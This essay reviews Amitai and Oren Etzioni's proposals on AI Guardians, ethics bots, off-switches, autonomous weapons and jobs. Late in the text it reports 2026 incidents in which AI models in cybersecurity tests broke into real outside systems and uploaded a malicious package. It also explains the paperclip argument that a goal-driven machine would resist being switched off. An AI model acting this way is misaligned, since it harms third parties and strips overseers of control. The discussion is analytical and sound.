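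The court now knows that the program discriminated but not why. The bank may have lied about its instructions, or the program may have inferred race from other data and, without being told to, used it as a convenient proxy for class, education and geography. A human expert cannot tell which by reading the program, so the Etzionis propose that the court use an Interrogator.

They did not say how an Interrogator would work. It could submit thousands of invented applications in pairs that differ in a single detail, such as the applicant's shopping habits, and see which details change the decision. If those details also predict race, the Interrogator has found the stand-in for race. This evidence would be very useful, and a person could not gather it by hand.

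It would not prove what the bank intended, however, because the same program could result from a secret instruction or from careless training. A court would learn more from the bank's emails. Intent also matters less than the Etzionis supposed. Their footnote on its importance cites *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court held that an employer's hiring tests could be illegal even without intent to discriminate.

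The Etzionis claimed that Guardians would be cheaper than human inspectors and more discreet, having "no motives or interests of their own". But the people who build and pay for a Guardian do have interests, and they can choose what it looks for. Under the 2016 proposal, manufacturers and owners would install some Guardians, while courts and the police would use others. Ten years later, Oren was less willing to trust companies. In *Etzioni on AI*, Oren Etzioni (2026) recounted a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark in which both agreed that corporate self-regulation would not work.

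The Etzionis also did not think that a Guardian had to be more intelligent than the program it checked. They wrote that a circuit breaker protects a house's electrical system despite being far simpler. The comparison fits a speed monitor, which also checks one number against a limit, but not the loan case, where nobody can say in advance what a violation will look like. In *Keeping AI Legal*, they accepted that Guardians would have to become smarter as operational programs improved.

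Developers now use AI to monitor AI agents. Some legal scholars want to go further and build obedience to the law into the agents themselves. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, and that the law can give agents duties without treating them as persons. These scholars worry about an agent that helps its owner commit a crime. The Etzionis gave more thought to machines that stray from their instructions, and a Guardian installed by the owner does little to stop the owner from misusing the machine.

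Guardians could also enforce the law too thoroughly. If every car carried a monitor that reported to the police, nobody would get away with anything, and the Etzionis observed that free societies do not really want that. They proposed laws requiring most data from cameras and toll booths to be erased after a short time, and compulsory Guardians to check that surveillance programs complied.

### Ethics bots

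Although Etzioni founded communitarianism, he and Oren rejected in their first paper the idea that most machines owned by individuals should follow the community's values in choices the law leaves open. Their reasons were practical. People belong to several communities with different values. They may agree that the environment needs protection but not on whether a car should idle at a stop. Opinion polls do not help much, because the answers change with the wording and order of the questions. The Etzionis allowed that some kind of poll might be unavoidable for machines that serve a whole community, such as cameras that monitor public places for uncivil behavior.

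They then considered a libertarian solution, in which each owner would choose from a menu of moral settings. They liked the principle but thought few people would take the time to choose. Most users keep the default even when they have only two options, and a person with dozens of smart machines would face hundreds.

So the Etzionis proposed the ethics bot, a program that infers a person's moral preferences from records of their behavior and passes them on to that person's machines. Suppose a woman buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives to the Sierra Club and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot infers that she cares about the environment and sets her driverless car to buy the cleanest fuel, switch off its engine at stops and use the air conditioning only on hot days. For a selfish owner, it would look for the lowest prices regardless of how the sellers treated their workers. The Etzionis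 called the idea "a marriage between libertarianism" and AI, since each person supplies their own definition of the good.

The Etzionis considered the Nest thermostat a simple ethics bot. It observed a household for a week, learned what temperatures the residents liked, and saved energy when nobody was home. But those temperatures don't show what the residents value, since a family may keep its house cold because it cares about the climate or because it can't pay for heating.

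The Etzionis preferred to infer people's values from behavior rather than interviews because people flatter themselves. A man may say he goes to church every week when his car is usually at the golf course. That is a fair reason to distrust what he says, but it does not show that he values golf over church. He may believe he ought to be in church and feel bad about missing it. In *The Moral Dimension*, Amitai had criticized economists for overlooking this struggle between what people want and what they think is right. An ethics bot that infers values from behavior overlooks it too, and could make a person's lapses permanent by automating them.

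The Etzionis partly allowed for this. Owners could correct the bot, use it to compare their giving with their neighbors', or tell it in advance to mute the horn if they honked in a rage. These are good uses, but they all depend on the kind of person the owner wants to become, which past behavior may not reveal. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", which would advise people by taking their own principles into account.

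Language models have made it easier to infer someone's views. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That suggests a basic ethics bot is feasible, but the study predicted survey answers rather than conduct, and it relied on interviews, which the Etzionis had ranked below records of behavior.

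The bot would also need very personal information about its owner. The Etzionis answered that nobody would have to use one, and that data brokers already held up to 1,500 items on each person. Yet a year earlier Amitai had warned that the danger to privacy came from combining scattered records into a profile, which an ethics bot would have to do.

### Overrides, rare crashes and the off-switch

Even a well-guided machine will sometimes do what its owner does not want. A passenger in a self-driving car who sees people trapped in a burning vehicle needs to be able to override the car and stop to help, but a drunk or furious passenger could use the same override to cause a crash. The Etzionis generally favored an override, because free societies let people control their own tools and punish abuse afterwards. They added that a program could evaluate each override and pull the car over if the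 person began to drive dangerously.

Philosophers often discuss unavoidable crashes through the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The Etzionis thought it a poor model for driverless cars because it allows only two options, both terrible, and rules out anything else a real driver might try. It also encourages people to design rules around freak events, though lawyers have long known that "hard cases make bad law".

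For the very rare cases that neither the law nor an ethics bot covers, the Etzionis proposed that the car choose at random whom to harm, and that no-fault insurance compensate the victims. If a situation kept recurring, people would update the rules. Random choice means that no manufacturer has to rank human lives. But it is still a moral rule that someone has to program, and many people would object if a random choice led a car to hit five people when it could have hit one. The Etzionis' main reply was that such cases hardly ever happen.

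On the question of who guards the guardians, the Etzionis wrote, "We have no new answer to this question," and added that nobody had ever answered it well. For the time being, they wanted every smart machine to have an easily found off-switch that shuts down both the operational program and its Guardian. A passenger can use such a switch when a car swerves, but the applicants in the loan case had no access to the bank's switch, and the bank might have seen no reason to use it for three years.

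## Autonomous weapons, superintelligence and jobs: his public positions, 2016–2023

The Etzionis applied a similar test to weapons and wanted governments to ban those that nobody could switch off. Otherwise they were wary of regulation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, which the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology published in 2017, they agreed with a Stanford study panel that rules for AI in general made no sense, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ widely from one use to another. They thought weapons needed limits soon and job losses needed a national inquiry, but they saw no urgency in addressing the fear that machines would take over the world.

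### The debate over autonomous weapons

Their article "Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems" (2017), written for the US Army journal *Military Review*, reviewed the arguments for and against such weapons. Amitai adapted it as a chapter of *Happiness is the Wrong Metric* (2018).

The military's reasons for using autonomous weapons are mostly practical. An army that has them needs fewer soldiers for each mission, can fight in places people can't reach, and loses fewer of its own troops. Robots suit work that the Pentagon calls "dull", "dangerous" and "dirty", such as long flights, bomb disposal and missions in radioactive areas. They react faster than people and can keep fighting after the enemy has cut their communications. The Etzionis also repeated the claim that a soldier in Afghanistan cost about $850,000 a year, while the TALON, a small armed robot, cost $230,000 to build. But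 the comparison is weak, because the TALON works by remote control and does only a fraction of a soldier's job.

Some supporters also made a moral case. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it has no reason to shoot first and ask questions later. He also argued that it feels no fear or hysteria and might report a war crime that human comrades would cover up. Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Pryer added that extreme stress can shut down a soldier's self-control. But he also warned that robot warfare outrages the populations whose support the United States needs.

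On the other side, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey pointed out that the law of war requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, which is hard even for people. The ethicist Robert Sparrow argued that someone must be answerable for civilian deaths, and that nobody clearly is when a machine has picked the target. Human Rights Watch worried that dictators could turn robots against their own people, since robots would not refuse to fire, as soldiers sometimes do when ordered to shoot their neighbors.

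Several military lawyers replied that even a weapon that cannot recognize civilians could be lawful where there are none, such as underwater or against tanks in a desert. The Etzionis accepted this but noted that it was no argument against banning such weapons on most other battlefields.

### Where to draw the line

Treaties already ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, and the Etzionis took these as evidence that a ban on some autonomous weapons was possible. But autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines, because autonomy comes in degrees and many weapons already in service have some of it. The Etzionis sorted weapons by what the human does.

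| Human role | How the weapon works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Finds targets but fires only on a human command | Israel's Iron Dome, which predicts a rocket's path and leaves a soldier to decide whether to intercept it |
| On the loop | Selects and attacks targets itself, but a human can override it | The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which tracks and fires at incoming missiles |
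| Out of the loop | Selects and attacks targets with no human involved | A bomber that nobody can recall after launch |

The Etzionis cited an estimate that at least 30 countries had or were developing weapons with a human on the loop. They could not imagine governments giving these up, so they proposed a ban only on fully autonomous weapons, whose missions nobody can abort. If such a weapon malfunctions and heads for a city, nobody can stop it. It can also go on killing after the two sides have made peace, like a forgotten landmine. If governments agreed on this ban and on a way to verify it, they could then try to limit weapons with high but not full autonomy.

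In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, the Etzionis called a pause in developing autonomous weapons "sensible" until governments agreed on limits. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, had asked for a moratorium in 2013. Yet in the Military Review article the Etzionis doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on research, because engineers can build and test these weapons in small workshops that satellites would miss. They expected a ban to cover deployment and perhaps mass production. A pause would be hard to enforce for the same reason, and they did not explain how a government could tell whether its rivals were observing one.

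They considered why a country might want a weapon it could not recall. They took from the strategist Thomas Schelling the point that a threat to retaliate is more believable if nobody can call it off. They thought governments might give up this advantage to be sure that the fighting would stop when they ended a war.

The line they chose is less clear than it looks. South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry robot on the border with the North, can be set to fire its machine gun by itself or to wait for a soldier to fire it, and an inspector could not easily tell which setting the army would use in a war. A weapon that accepts an order to abort can also no longer be recalled once the enemy jams the signal. Even with a working signal, the human may be too slow. The Etzionis themselves wrote that only an AI Guardian could stop an attack in time if a child ran into the target area. If they are right, the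 person officially supervising a fast weapon has little control over it.

### Objections from both sides

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a treaty since 2013, wants a much wider ban. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he uses the UN definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He exempts missile defenses because their targets are not people. Russell would therefore allow the Phalanx to shoot at missiles but ban an antipersonnel drone even if its operator could call it back.

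Russell is more worried about how many weapons could be used at once than about whether they hit the right target, which he thinks both sides have paid too much attention to. A flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of these robots. Since none needs its own operator, a small group could release them all at once, with instructions to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city or every member of an ethnic group.

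The Etzionis' ban would not prevent this, because a manufacturer could comply by adding a recall signal that people planning a massacre would not want to use. This seems to be the most serious gap in their proposal. It arises because they define the danger as loss of control, even though the people in control may themselves be dangerous.

Russell also describes a compromise from a meeting between supporters and opponents of a ban. It would set a minimum size for autonomous weapons, much as an 1868 declaration banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. That would rule out the swarms but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell considers it better than nothing, but it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill.

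The Etzionis had speculated that countries might one day send only machines into combat and accept the result. Russell dismisses this idea, writing that if it were possible, "we could also settle wars by playing tiddlywinks." In his view, wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction.

Others oppose any ban. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that rules should develop along with the technology, and that the United States should work out norms for these weapons openly and avoid a grand treaty. The Etzionis called this "a communitarian solution", since it relies more on shared expectations than on law. Amitai, though a communitarian himself, did not think it was enough for weapons that nobody can call back.

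American and British diplomats have argued that automated targeting protects civilians because it is more precise. Russell replies that they assume armies will use the new weapons just as they use today's drones. If more groups use the new weapons, more often and in more confused situations, civilian deaths could rise even though each strike is more accurate.

UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, but the narrow ban the Etzionis hoped for still does not exist. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The talks will continue until 2028. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI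 killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to both Russia and the United States.

The United States and China have gone a little further in words. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The Etzionis assumed that no country would give up these weapons unless its adversaries did, and neither side can rely much on an unwritten promise.

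### Machines without goals of their own

The Etzionis were much less worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the heading "AI Doomsayers" in *Keeping AI Legal*, they described those who feared it as a small but often-cited group and compared them to earlier opponents of new technology, such as the Luddites, who smashed mechanical looms.

They mainly argued that a machine does not acquire desires by becoming smarter. People worry about released prisoners and unsupervised teenagers because both may have desires that someone was holding back. A machine has no such desires, however intelligent it is, so giving it freedom would not release any. They found it hard to see why driverless cars "would unite to march on Washington."

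They also argued that slowing down the whole field would put too much at risk for a speculative threat. AI already helped doctors detect cancer and aircraft avoid collisions. In one study a robot stitched a cut intestine better than human surgeons, and in 60 percent of trials it did so without help. The Etzionis also doubted that a worldwide ban would work, and they left the subject to "conferences and workshops".

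Their own article includes the best-known reply to their main argument. They quote a newspaper's account of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, programmed to make paper clips, which becomes superintelligent and eventually turns everything on Earth, including the human race, into paper clips. The machine does what its makers asked, without rebelling or developing a desire of its own, but they forgot to specify what else mattered. A machine with almost any goal would also have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off.

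The Etzionis did not answer this and instead said that machines were unlikely to develop a "will" to dominate, though the example does not require such a will. Their position is even odder because their case for AI Guardians depended on the claim that machines stray from their instructions.

Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,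 but it found no attempt at concealment.

As the Etzionis would have expected, the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, and a human mistake had let them out. The break-ins are still strong evidence that a machine can do harm without any will of its own, so "no goals of their own" is a poor reason for reassurance. The incidents do not show that a more capable system would try to take over, and they fell far short of the disasters that Bostrom and others fear.

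The argument about costs has held up better, at least against a general ban on AI, but governments have many options between such a ban and doing nothing. The Etzionis mentioned one, the lawyer Matthew Scherer's proposal for an agency to certify that AI programs are safe, but never explained what was wrong with it.

### Jobs and the Cyber Age Commission

The Etzionis considered jobs a more urgent problem. They noted that 1.1 million American secretarial jobs had disappeared between 2000 and 2010, and that automation was now reaching professions such as law. New technology had always destroyed jobs, but they feared that this time it would create too few to replace them, because a few programmers could write software that does the work of several hundred thousand people.

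The Etzionis admitted that economists disagreed. Etzioni cites one study that put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation, and another that found only 9 percent of jobs automatable across 21 developed countries. The second looked at separate tasks within each job, many of which a machine could not take over. So the Etzionis asked for a nonpartisan body, such as the National Academy of Sciences, to review all the evidence first.

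If the review found a serious shortage of jobs, the Etzionis wanted the president to appoint a Cyber Age Commission, modeled on the 9/11 Commission. Its members would include former officials from both parties, business and labor leaders, and AI experts. The commission would consider retraining, public works, a basic income and shorter working weeks. They thought its most important task would be to hold public hearings and start a national dialogue about what kind of life Americans wanted, which was Amitai's usual method.

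In his 2018 book, Amitai found each of the usual remedies for job loss insufficient. For example, if an economy has 100 jobs, loses 20 and cannot fill another three because workers lack the skills, perfect retraining lowers unemployment only from 23 to 20 percent. A basic income of $10,000 for every American would cost nearly $3 trillion a year, more than three times what the country then spent on welfare.

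He therefore hoped for a change in what people want. In what he called the "New Athens", people would work and buy less once they had met their basic needs, and spend more time on family, friends, community, and spiritual or intellectual pursuits. He cited surveys in which 35 percent of Americans called themselves very happy in 1957 and 32 percent in 1993, though average income after inflation had roughly doubled between 1960 and 1990. He knew that most communities founded on austerity had failed, so he wanted to cap consumption rather than abolish it. He also insisted that nobody should preach this restraint to the poor. To spread the income from automation more evenly, the Etzionis suggested taxes on consumption or carbon, plus a small levy on short-term financial transactions.

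The collapse had not come by late 2026. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America (December 2026), compared with the 4.8 percent Etzioni gave for January 2017. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had blamed on AI, a small number for an economy of that size. These figures do not show the large net loss of jobs he had predicted, although, as Etzioni would have objected, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and does not measure how good the remaining jobs are.

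### The last interview

When Demling interviewed Amitai and his son Oren for Der Spiegel in 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the two no longer agreed about everything. The magazine printed the interview under Amitai's statement that AI would destroy the truth and Oren's that he feared people, not the tool.

Oren still held the position he and Amitai had shared in 2017. He called the idea of a murderous AI science fiction and said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was somewhat intelligent but had no will of its own. He said people would decide how much autonomy to give it.

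Amitai disagreed with this last point. He thought people had lost control of technological and economic progress during the Industrial Revolution and had been trying to regain it ever since, and that AI made this harder. A new drug needs official approval, he said, but if a few young men in San Francisco invented a better way to fake the news that night, everyone else would have to live with it. He doubted that societies could still choose which technologies to accept, but he was not predicting that machines would revolt.

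Amitai did not conclude that the United States needed a single broad AI law. In the English excerpts in *Drug*, a post on the novelist Grunberg's blog, he dismisses OpenAI's call for regulation as "just PR" and warns that industry would capture the agencies enforcing a very broad law. Oren wanted to adapt existing laws on subjects such as copyright and drug research. Their views on this had changed little since 2017, though Amitai never explained how to establish anything like drug approval for AI without a broad law.

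His worry about truth was newer; the 2017 essay on regulation had not discussed fake news or images. "You can no longer believe your own eyes and ears," he said, and he called this a challenge for democracy and community. The worry makes sense for someone who relied on moral dialogue, which is difficult when people cannot agree on what has happened. Oren proposed watermarks for AI-generated material and better education. He told Demling that a scammer had posed as a colleague of his, and that he realized it only when the messages turned to Apple gift cards.

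They also differed on weapons. Amitai wanted an international agreement requiring a human to have the last word on irreversible decisions about highly destructive offensive weapons, but he thought it unlikely because America was "already in an indirect war with China". Oren supported defensive autonomous weapons, which he said protected kindergartens and hospitals in Israel and Ukraine. Six years earlier, the two had written that it is often unclear whether a weapon is offensive or defensive, since a missile shield can let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

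Despite his worries, Amitai said he would welcome a computer that told lonely people in nursing homes it was happy to listen to them. He was also encouraged by workers who refused to return to the office after the pandemic because they wanted more time with their families, a choice close to what he had hoped for in the New Athens.

Oren told Demling that the use of AI in the coming presidential election frightened him most. According to the investment firm Aleph, he founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit to fight political deepfakes, which launched in April 2024, seven months before the vote.
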